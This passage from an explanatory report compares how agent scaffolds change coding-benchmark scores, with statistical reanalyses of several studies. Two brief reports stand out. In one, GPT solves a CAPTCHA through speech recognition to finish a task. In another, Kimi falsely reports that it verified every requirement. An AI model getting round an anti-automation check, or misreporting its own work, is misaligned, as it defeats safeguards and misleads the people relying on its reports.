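The clearest exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 70.1% of tasks on the larger set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode limits each reply to 32,000 tokens and, unlike Claude Code, doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply is cut off. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed, nearly all without any change to the code.

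The cutoffs probably explain about half the deficit. When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either run had crashed or hit a step, time or reply limit, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by 3.4 points instead of 7.9, and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6 instead of 9.2.

Some of the cutoffs may have been bad luck. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cutoff or without changing any code. The unmodified scaffold passed 58.5% of the new attempts, and a version that asked the model to continue passed 63.4%, which was not a significant improvement. OpenCode had no exact rerun on the whole larger set with this model, but it trailed by 6 and 7 points in a run without the preinstalled search program. The deficit is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than in the main run.

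OpenCode also had the largest lead in the study. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. The cause is unclear, and the same lead was under 2 points on the larger set. Because this was the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, chance probably accounts for part of it. The *p*-value, estimated from the 95% interval, is about 0.008 alone but about 0.16 after a simple correction for 21 comparisons.

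There is better evidence that OpenCode's relative performance depends on the model. On the hard set, its differences from the other two scaffolds varied more across the seven models than chance would predict (*p* = 0.013 and 0.019, before correction).

Some conditions differed between scaffolds, so Liu and Han checked whether these could explain the results.

| Condition that differed | Check | Result |
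|---|---|---|
| OpenCode had 96 minutes per hard task with Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Code had 10 hours | Gave OpenCode 10 hours | Solved 32 of 89 attempts, compared with 31 of 89 before |
| OpenCode doesn't continue replies that reach its limit | Raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks | Solved 99 of 146 attempts, compared with 86 (*p* = 0.076) |
| Claude Code reached other companies' models through a compatibility layer | Ran Opus 5.5 natively in all three scaffolds | Claude Code had no lead on the hard set and led by about 2 points on the larger one |
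| Time and reply limits | Matched them for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set | All three scaffolds scored between 81.8% and 83.6% |

The reply limit seems to be the only factor that made a scaffold fail many tasks. An evaluator might reasonably count those failures against OpenCode, since customers would run into the same limit, or might change the setting first to compare the scaffolds' designs.

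### Which published gains would hold up

If two runs disagree on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). For a test to detect a true difference 80% of the time, that difference must be roughly 2.8 standard errors.

At the 14% disagreement rate Liu and Han used, 445 tasks give a standard error of 1.8 points and a detection limit of about 5 points. Their exact calculation gives 5.2. For the 45 tasks in the hard set, the same formula gives a limit of almost 16 points, but two runs that disagree on 14% of tasks can't differ by more than 14 points. So at that rate, no difference on the hard set has an 80% chance of being detected. A 13-point difference has about an even chance.

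The table applies these limits to gains that Liu and Han cite, assuming one run per scaffold. One gain comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Two come from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that tests several scaffolds with the same model, and one comes from Harness-Bench, which runs six scaffolds with the same group of models.

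| Published difference | Points | Could 45 tasks support it? | Could 445? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's scaffold over Claude Code, with Zhipu's model | 2.4 | No | No |
| Best and worst of five scaffolds, Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 | No | Just short |
| Two scaffolds with Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.7 | No | Yes |
| Best and worst of three scaffolds with Opus 4.7, Agents' Last Exam | 7.2 | No | Yes |
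| Largest difference in Vats and Golev | 8.0 | No | Yes |
| Best and worst of six scaffolds, Harness-Bench | 23.8 | Probably | Yes |
| Best and worst of five scaffolds, early version of Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 | Probably | Yes |

Forty-five tasks could be enough to detect the two largest differences, because gaps that large require the scaffolds to disagree on far more than 14% of the tasks. The "yes" in the middle rows is slightly too lenient, because comparing the best and worst of several scaffolds inflates the gap and a fair test needs a higher threshold. A detectable gap could still come from a poor adapter, as OpenClaw's results showed.

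Repeated runs can detect smaller gains, but it takes many of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which estimates that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point gain about 36.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared τ-bench's four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. GPT-4o's rank depended on the scaffold, but the test had only one run per cell.

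| Tasks solved (of 15) | Tool-calling | Few-shot | Act | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks. But when Sonnet ran again in the tool-calling scaffold with nothing changed, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. None of the three models showed a significant difference between its best and worst scaffolds.

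The ReAct scaffold came last with all three models, which hints at a real effect. Across the three models, switching from each model's best scaffold to ReAct produced 15 losses and 5 gains, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. That overstates the evidence, because the models attempted the same tasks and the best and worst scaffolds were chosen for comparison after the results were known.

### Tokens and money

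Scaffolds differed more clearly in cost than in score, though the cost gap again depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much per task as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded on 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode on 36, a difference too small to show that the extra spending helped. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

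Each model call re-sends the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the history so far. If the prompt and tool descriptions take *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, a run of *n* steps sends roughly *nP* + *gn*²/2 tokens. An extra step therefore adds more tokens to a long run than to a short one.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had by far the shortest prompt of the three scaffolds but used the most tokens. Its fixed text was about 800 tokens, compared with about 16,600 for Claude Code. However, it took 141 steps, adding about 1,000 tokens each, while Claude Code took 104, adding about 1,300 each. The formula gives roughly 10 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 9 million for Claude Code.

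Other studies report much larger gaps. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 9 to 18 between scaffolds running the same model. Vats and Golev report a factor of 40 between OpenCode and Goose, another open-source scaffold, but Goose's count looks too low. With one model it comes to about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to hold the instructions and the conversation so far. They acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap.

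Such errors are easy to make because software libraries count cached tokens differently. In the first version of the paper, Arjmandi counted them twice for the neutral scaffold and reported that it cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but it leaves out 58 runs with no usage record.

A tight token budget can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% in all three scaffolds. Liu and Han then rescored the finished runs, counting any that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as failures. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Agents that knew about the limit might have used fewer tokens, but the scaffolds could still rank quite differently in a study with a tight budget than in one where every run could finish.

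## Sixty-six pairings of models and scaffolds

In Liu and Han's tests, swapping the scaffold usually changed the results no more than a rerun did. In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a more varied group of scaffolds in *Finding the Right Fit* and got much larger differences. On one benchmark, Claude led GPT by 8 points in one scaffold and trailed it by 30 in another.

The study ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, which brings the total to 66 scores. The four scaffolds that ran every model differ a lot:

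- **PI** is the simplest. It has four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running shell commands.
- **OpenHands** is an open platform for models from many companies. It ends a run after 500 steps, or earlier if the agent keeps repeating itself.
- **DeepSeek Harness** has 26 tools.
- **openJiuwen** is a framework for building agents. Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its parts. On two benchmarks they also had it tell the model how much time was left, which may have given it a small advantage.

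The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. TUA-Bench has 120 tasks on general terminal use, each with a 40-minute limit, and ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professional work. Both benchmarks give partial credit. The 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 are harder command-line problems with an eight-hour limit, and the agent either passes or fails.

### Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench 4

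In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two models depends on the scaffold.

Each task counts once. The study didn't measure how much scores vary between runs, but the counts allow a rough test. A score of *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Claude in OpenHands, that is √(0.571 × 0.429/63), or 6.2 points. The table treats the four scores as independent.

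| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's lead in OpenHands | 7.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT's lead in PI | 30.2 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Shift in the gap between the two scaffolds | 38.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 |

The usual threshold is a ratio of about 2. GPT's lead in PI and the shift in the gap both pass it easily, but Claude's lead in OpenHands doesn't. The evidence that the scaffold changes the gap between the models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which model is ahead. The two models could be equally good in OpenHands, in which case the scaffold would change the size of GPT's lead without putting Claude ahead.

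Treating the scores as independent probably overstates the errors, because all four agents attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. There were no reruns, but if runs vary independently from task to task, the noise between reruns can't be larger than the errors in the table. A fault that affected many runs at once could still distort a score.

Claude's lead also differs more between PI and OpenHands than between any other two scaffolds, and picking the extremes exaggerates an interaction. A test of whether the lead is the same in all four scaffolds gives a chi-squared statistic of 10.0 with three degrees of freedom (*p* ≈ 0.02). This is weaker evidence, but still significant at the usual 5% level.

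The other two benchmarks support the same conclusion.

| Claude's lead over GPT (points) | OpenHands | openJiuwen | DeepSeek Harness | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +4.2 | −1.0 | −5.5 | −7.2 |
| ALE-CLI | −0.7 | −5.4 | −5.5 | −8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +7.9 | −12.7 | −17.5 | −30.2 |

The ranking didn't reverse on ALE-CLI, where GPT was ahead in all four scaffolds. But if the scaffolds are ordered by how well Claude did relative to GPT, the order is the same on all three benchmarks, with OpenHands first and PI last. Four scaffolds can be ordered in 24 ways, so if there were no interaction between model and scaffold, the order would match on all three benchmarks only about once in 24², or 576, times. The middle two scaffolds are almost level on ALE-CLI, so a little luck was involved, but the pattern is hard to explain by chance.

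Most of the shift on Terminal-Bench comes from Claude. It solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, a drop of 3.2 standard errors, whereas GPT's gain of seven tasks was only 1.3 standard errors. The main question is why Claude did so badly in PI.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with four runs per task. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex and lost by 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode. Even if a task's four runs always had the same result, the change in the gap between the two scaffolds would be 2.6 standard errors, but DeepSeek's lead in Codex would be at most about one standard error. As in the previous case, there is fairly strong evidence that the gap depends on the scaffold, but not that the model ahead in one of the scaffolds is really better there.

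### The best scaffold on each benchmark

The highest-scoring scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models.

| Best scaffold (lead over the next best, in points) | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | openJiuwen (1.0) | PI (1.8) | PI (4.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code (3.5) | Claude Code (1.1) | OpenHands (7.9) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | openJiuwen (5.0) | OpenHands (0.4) | DeepSeek Harness (1.6) |
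| GLM-5.3 | openJiuwen (0.2) | OpenHands (3.4) | DeepSeek Harness (1.6) |
| Kimi K3 | openJiuwen (5.6) | openJiuwen (6.9) | openJiuwen (11.1) |

Many of these wins were tiny. GLM solved 27 Terminal-Bench tasks in DeepSeek Harness and 26 in OpenHands, and on TUA-Bench openJiuwen beat OpenHands by 0.15 points. If OpenHands had solved two more tasks on each of those benchmarks, it would have been GLM's best scaffold on all three. The same change would have made PI the best scaffold on all three for GPT, and openJiuwen the best for DeepSeek. A rerun of the study could easily produce different winners, so this table is weak evidence that the best scaffold depends on the task.

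There is stronger evidence that Kimi does better in openJiuwen. On every benchmark, openJiuwen's lead with Kimi was the largest of the five. Across the three benchmarks, Kimi did better in openJiuwen on 55 tasks and better in the runner-up on 27. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.3%. However, Kimi's result was the most striking of five, and the chance of seeing such a split in at least one of five results is higher.

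### Vendor scaffolds with their own models

Li and colleagues compare Claude Code and Codex with the best of the other scaffolds. Claude Code led by 3.5 points on TUA-Bench and 1.1 on ALE-CLI, and trailed OpenHands by 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. Codex trailed on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 5 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a vendor's own scaffold is not reliably the best one for its model.

This is a demanding standard, since the best of four scores partly reflects luck. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code trails by five tasks, again about 0.9 standard errors, and Codex trails by three. Someone choosing a scaffold without testing it would want to know how the vendor's scaffold compares with a typical alternative. DeepSeek's model in DeepSeek Harness is also a vendor pairing, although the study doesn't count it as one.

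| Lead over the average of the other scaffolds (points) | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Claude Code | +7.0 (1st of 5) | +4.8 (1st of 5) | +8.3 (2nd of 5) |
| GPT in Codex | −0.6 (4th of 5) | +1.8 (3rd of 5) | +1.6 (2nd of 5) |
| DeepSeek in DeepSeek Harness | −7.0 (4th of 4) | −9.0 (4th of 4) | +3.7 (1st of 4) |

By this measure, Claude Code was a good choice for Claude, Codex was about average for GPT, and DeepSeek Harness was a poor choice for DeepSeek on two of the three benchmarks. Claude Code and Codex were also the cheapest scaffolds for their models on Terminal-Bench, but not on the other two. Cost had little to do with quality. For example, GPT solved 38 Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 33 in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

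Claude Code ran only with Claude in this study, so the results can't show whether it suits Claude in particular or is a good scaffold in general. *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of professional patent work, suggests it is a good scaffold in general. Five of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had their highest average score in Claude Code, but Opus did best in Hermes. With the same six models in each scaffold, Claude Code averaged 30.3 and Codex 25.4.

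Vendor scaffolds had no general advantage in other tests. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), which covers early drug research, PI beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with Claude models (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8), although it had done so badly with Claude on Terminal-Bench. PI also beat Codex by 5.5 points with GPT models (1.2 to 9.8), but Codex never showed the model any figures, which may account for some of its deficit.

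*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) tests how well agents improve another agent's scaffold, with three runs per condition. Across five models and four tasks, the model vendor's scaffold beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20. The task seems to have mattered more than who made the scaffold. All five models did better in their vendor's scaffold than in OpenCode when improving an agent that answered GAIA questions. When the agent being improved did research in a fixed set of documents, all five did better in mini-SWE-agent than in their vendor's scaffold.

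### What went wrong in the logs

To look for causes, Li and colleagues compared ten cases where the same model attempted the same Terminal-Bench task in both OpenHands and PI. They found 192 signs of failure, such as error messages, and the model responded to 180 of them unprompted. Most often it diagnosed or patched the problem, which worked 116 times out of 133. The models could usually repair an error once they received it, and the larger differences arose when the scaffold ended the run or never returned the error.

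**Hung commands.** Like Inspect's `bash()`, PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that waits for input can block a run until the task's deadline. This happened in 34 PI runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench. In one task, Kimi had to move a text box in an image and started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to quit. In PI, the command never returned, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no output. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the shell reported a timeout after 300 seconds. Kimi worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, and passed the task in 11 minutes. GPT set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in PI, which probably prevented many such failures.

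OpenHands has a stuck detector that ends a run when the agent gets stuck in a loop. According to OpenHands, three identical actions that all produce errors are enough to trigger it. The detector ended 55 runs, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had kept calling the editing tool without the text it was supposed to insert. On one task, Kimi finished designing its solution but then made the same faulty call four times, and the detector ended the run before Kimi had written any code. Kimi passed the task with the same design in PI and openJiuwen.

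These stops may explain about half of Kimi's deficit in OpenHands. Out of 282 tasks, Kimi earned the equivalent of 106 solved in OpenHands and 150 in openJiuwen, counting partial credit. If the 48 runs had gone as well as Kimi's other OpenHands runs, they would have added about 22 to the OpenHands total. The true figure is lower if Kimi tends to get stuck on hard tasks.

When a reply is cut off at the output limit, PI ends the run, OpenHands carries on, and openJiuwen asks the model to continue and keeps its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Errors in the provider's stream ended another 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues count these as scaffold failures, presumably because a better scaffold would have recovered, but they may be due as much to the provider's service during those runs as to PI.

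All this explains Kimi's results better than Claude's. Claude solved 17 fewer Terminal-Bench tasks in PI than in OpenHands, and this interaction, the largest in the study, is still mostly unexplained. The 34 hung runs were spread over ten pairings of model and benchmark, an average of only 3.4 each. Claude's runs in PI were also the most expensive on Terminal-Bench, at about $20 per task, so most of them probably didn't end early.

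A pattern in the logs can also accompany low scores without causing them. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 on the office-work benchmark ClawMark in both PI and Codex, compared with 70 in OpenCode. In 40.5% of the PI runs, the model planned an action in its reasoning but then returned neither a tool call nor any text. This happened in only 6.75% of the Codex runs, although scores there were just as low. Within each scaffold, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest.

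Vats and Golev found that each scaffold's typical failures recurred with both of their models. For example, agents in OpenHands tended to run out of turns, and agents in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. This is compatible with Kimi's trouble in OpenHands, since a scaffold may determine how runs fail while the model's behavior determines how often they fail.

### Defaults and design

Some of these behaviours would be easy to change, and others are part of how the scaffold works.

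| Behaviour | Scaffold | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands have no time limit | PI | A short add-on |
| Repeated errors end the run | OpenHands | One setting, `stuck_detection` |
| A cut-off reply ends the run | PI | Code that asks the model to continue |
| Kimi often misuses the editing tool | OpenHands | Different tools |

Time limits are the clearest example of a default. In Claude Code, the limit is one line in a settings file, according to Anthropic, and OpenHands has a single parameter for how long its terminal waits. For PI, *pi-bash-timeout* (cad0p, 2026) is a small add-on that applies a 120-second limit whenever the model hasn't set one.

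The add-on keeps any limit that the model sets, so it would change less for GPT than for a model that rarely sets one. It would therefore probably shrink the interaction between model and scaffold. It could also do harm, since two minutes is too short for some builds and training runs, and Terminal-Bench allows eight hours per task.

Switching off the stuck detector is just as easy but might not help, because Kimi could repeat the same faulty call until it reached the 500-step limit. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The cause therefore seems to be OpenHands' tools, and replacing them would mean testing a different scaffold.

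Li and colleagues didn't rerun the affected pairings with these defaults changed one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the interaction would remain. Their scores mostly reflect the scaffolds as shipped. That makes them useful to a customer choosing between products, but less useful for judging whether a simple loop is worse for Claude than an elaborate one.

A more persistent scaffold may also raise scores in ways an evaluator doesn't want. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. The run ended there in PI and DeepSeek Harness, with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent the model a standard message to continue. GPT then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks. Inspect's `react()` sends a similar message by default.

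Other failures look harder to fix with a setting. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen asks the model to check its work before finishing, but this check did not determine the outcome of any paired run that the team read. In one task, Kimi had to build a simulated game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It checked the output twice with the same flawed test and reported a perfect match, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

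### Three models that kept their order

*Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026) found a much steadier ranking. Li, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in three settings: Claude Code for every model, each vendor's own scaffold, and OpenCode. They used 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a model, and ran each one three times.

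| Average score (0 to 1) | Claude Code | Vendor scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 (same runs) | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The models ranked in the same order in all three settings, although Opus had only two distinct settings because Claude Code is its vendor's scaffold. The scaffold still affected the models differently. Kimi scored 5.5 points higher with its vendor's scaffold than with Claude Code, while GPT scored 1.9 points higher with its own vendor's. The 3.6-point difference between these gains was too small to overturn GPT's 7.6-point lead.

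The choice of scaffolds may explain much of the contrast with *Finding the Right Fit*. Claude Code, Codex, Kimi Code CLI and OpenCode are all full coding products, none as bare as PI. Comparing only mature products leaves out many of the defaults that ended runs early.

Scoring probably matters too. In *Beyond Final Scores*, each task starts with a working but slow or weak solution, and the score measures how far the agent improves it towards an expert's version. An agent whose run ends early can still get credit for the improvements it has made, while on Terminal-Bench an unfinished task usually scores zero. The results of Li, Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. The gap between Claude and GPT shifted by 38 points between OpenHands and PI on Terminal-Bench, but by only 11 on TUA-Bench and 8 on ALE-CLI, which both give partial credit.

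The overall order held steady, but it also reversed within some kinds of task. On the seven model-development tasks, GPT led Kimi by 6 points in Claude Code and trailed it by 11 in OpenCode. On the four GPU programming tasks, GPT led by 11 points in Claude Code but trailed by 1 when each model ran in its vendor's scaffold. These groups are too small to establish a reversal, even with three runs per task, but a researcher who had used only the model-development tasks would have reported that the ranking depends on the scaffold.

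## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold

In *Finding the Right Fit*, changing the scaffold could erase a large lead, while in *Beyond Final Scores* it barely changed the models' results. One way to compare such findings is to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the scaffolds and the particular pairings of the two. Two 2026 analyses of coding agents gave almost opposite answers. Scaffolds accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, while Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that on one public leaderboard the models accounted for nearly 90%.

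### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to keep the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks. Each model ran twice in each of three scaffolds built for the experiment. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one compresses the history, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries failed calls. The full one also checks the agent's work after each step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

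| Tasks solved (%), mean of two runs | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved scaffold | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full scaffold | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.17 and lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it, so their variance is (32.11 + 2.78 + 53.78) / 3 = 29.56. The three variances across scaffolds average 18.48 and the three across models average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. The ratios for the two rounds of runs, calculated separately, are 8.7 and 6.8.

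Zhang and colleagues offer this as evidence for what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. They argue that when models of similar ability work on multi-step tasks, scaffolds often cause at least as much variation in scores as models do, and sometimes far more.

The ratio of 7.8 doesn't separate the main effects of scaffold and model from the interaction between them. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that both averages in the ratio include the interaction, so the ratio is above 1 only when the scaffold effect is larger than the model effect. Splitting the variation in the nine scores into three parts gives 16.67 (88%) for the scaffolds, 0.56 (3%) for the models and 1.81 (9%) for the interaction. Adding 1.81 to each of the first two parts gives the original averages, 18.48 and 2.37.

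### How the choice of models and scaffolds shaped the ratio

Zhang and colleagues picked these models because they were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They designed the scaffolds to range from minimal to full. These choices made it likely that the variance would be small across models and large across scaffolds.

The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the study includes. If the study had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every scaffold, the average variance would have been about 17 across scaffolds and 70 across models, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to 0.24. With the original three models but without the minimal scaffold, the ratio would have been 3.3.

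The choice of near-equal models fits the thesis, which covers only models of similar ability. People often have to choose between such models, and adding a weak fourth model wouldn't help them. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard they used to find similar models may itself depend on scaffolds. They also say that the field has no standard measure of how different two scaffolds are, so the variance across scaffolds depends on which ones a study includes, and they don't claim that 7.8 would hold elsewhere.

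The step limit may have made the minimal scaffold look worse than it is. Every run was limited to 50 steps, and according to the logs, the minimal scaffold often used them all up before finishing. One of the models that Fan and colleagues tested averaged at least 77 steps on the same benchmark. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent, which keeps the whole history as the minimal scaffold does, was allowed 300 steps and roughly matched Claude Code.

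It is hard to tell how much chance affected the scores. The two runs in each cell were surprisingly close, never differing by more than one task. But in the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, equivalent to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. With that much noise, three equally good models would show an average variance of nearly 4, more than the 2.37 in the table, so the differences between models might be due entirely to chance. The average gain of 10 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one would still be far too large for chance to explain.

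The same doubt applies to the changes in ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons. In every reversal, the leading model was ahead by 2.5 points or less under at least one of the two scaffolds.

Proponents of the thesis say an experiment could refute it by finding more variation across models than across scaffolds. *Beyond Final Scores* comes close to doing so. Its rounded scores give an average variance of about 25 across models and 2 across scaffolds. This counts against the thesis only if Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code are of similar ability, and the thesis gives no independent way to decide that. If any large gap in scores is taken to mean that the models weren't comparable, almost no result could refute the thesis.

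### Treating a leaderboard as an exam

Bulut used existing results instead of running a new experiment. The analysis applies item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here each leaderboard run is treated as a test taker and each software task as a question.

If *p* is the chance that a run solves a task, the formula is:

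log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

The first three terms add up to the run's ability. The pair term is whatever the model and scaffold terms leave unexplained. When ability equals difficulty, the right-hand side is zero and the run has a 50% chance of solving the task. Bulut also used the software project that each task came from to help predict its difficulty.

Bulut's formula resembles the one Starace used to test for an interaction on GAIA, but Bulut treats models, scaffolds and model-scaffold pairs as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. On SWE-bench Verified, the variances were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for pairs. If an average run solves a task half the time, a model one standard deviation above average would raise the chance to 78%, a scaffold that far above average would raise it to 75%, and a pair would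 raise it to 63%.

Dividing each variance by the total gives its share. The brackets hold 95% intervals where Bulut reports them.

| Share of the variation in ability | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
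| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where they cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least reliable, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company enters its own model in its own scaffold, nobody else uses either, and the run solves 75% of tasks, the result could come from an excellent model in an ordinary scaffold or the reverse. In such cases the method divides the credit by assumption, in proportion to the overall variances.

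To avoid this problem, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. That left 35 runs covering ten models and ten scaffolds. In this group the scaffold's share fell to 14%, but the interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the data can't rule out the original 38%.

The drop from 38% to 14% is also mostly due to the models' greater variance. The variance of the scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while that of the models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. If the ten remaining models had varied only as much as those on the whole leaderboard, the same ten scaffolds would have had a share of 0.85 / (1.66 + 0.85 + 0.31), or 30%.

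Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better data. More than half of its 55 models were run with several scaffolds, most runs attempted each task five times, and one evaluation harness ran every submission. This makes the intervals much narrower. But teams still chose which models and scaffolds to combine, so a scaffold's estimated effect may include the skill and effort of the team that submitted it.

A few bad records can also distort the shares. Two SWE-bench runs had task results that contradicted their reported scores. One had a score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Bulut removed both runs and found that leaving them in would have raised the variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67.

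### Whether the two effects simply add up

If the pair term were always zero, each scaffold would raise or lower every model's ability by the same amount. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) assumes this, which makes it possible to predict the results of pairings that nobody has tried. It estimates the model's ability from its runs in other scaffolds and the scaffold's ability from its runs with other models, then uses the sum of the two to predict the result.

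Ge and colleagues compared the sum with seven other ways of combining the two abilities. They measured how often each method gave a higher chance of success to an attempt that succeeded than to one that failed. The sum did so 93.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% for using only the larger ability and 93.7% for using only the smaller. This test barely distinguished the methods, probably because the ranking of attempts depends mostly on task difficulty. Bulut found that difficulty alone could order the tasks within a run correctly about 92% of the time.

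Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from much of the same SWE-bench data. A simple sum of scaffold and model effects explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 average scores. That figure overstates the support for adding the effects, because the sum had 16 adjustable numbers to fit only 20 scores. The standard correction for this lowers it to about 95%. Liu and colleagues also tested nine interactions directly and found the six significant ones described at the start. In two of those six, the better scaffold changed with the model.

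Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Liu and colleagues worked in percentage points, while Ge and colleagues and Bulut worked in log-odds, the left-hand side of the formula above. A scaffold that adds 1 to the log-odds raises one model's chance of success from 50% to 73% and another's from 90% to 96%. The effect is the same for both models in log-odds, but it is 23 percentage points for the first and 6 for the second. The choice of scale can't explain a reversal, though, because the higher of two chances of success is higher on either scale.

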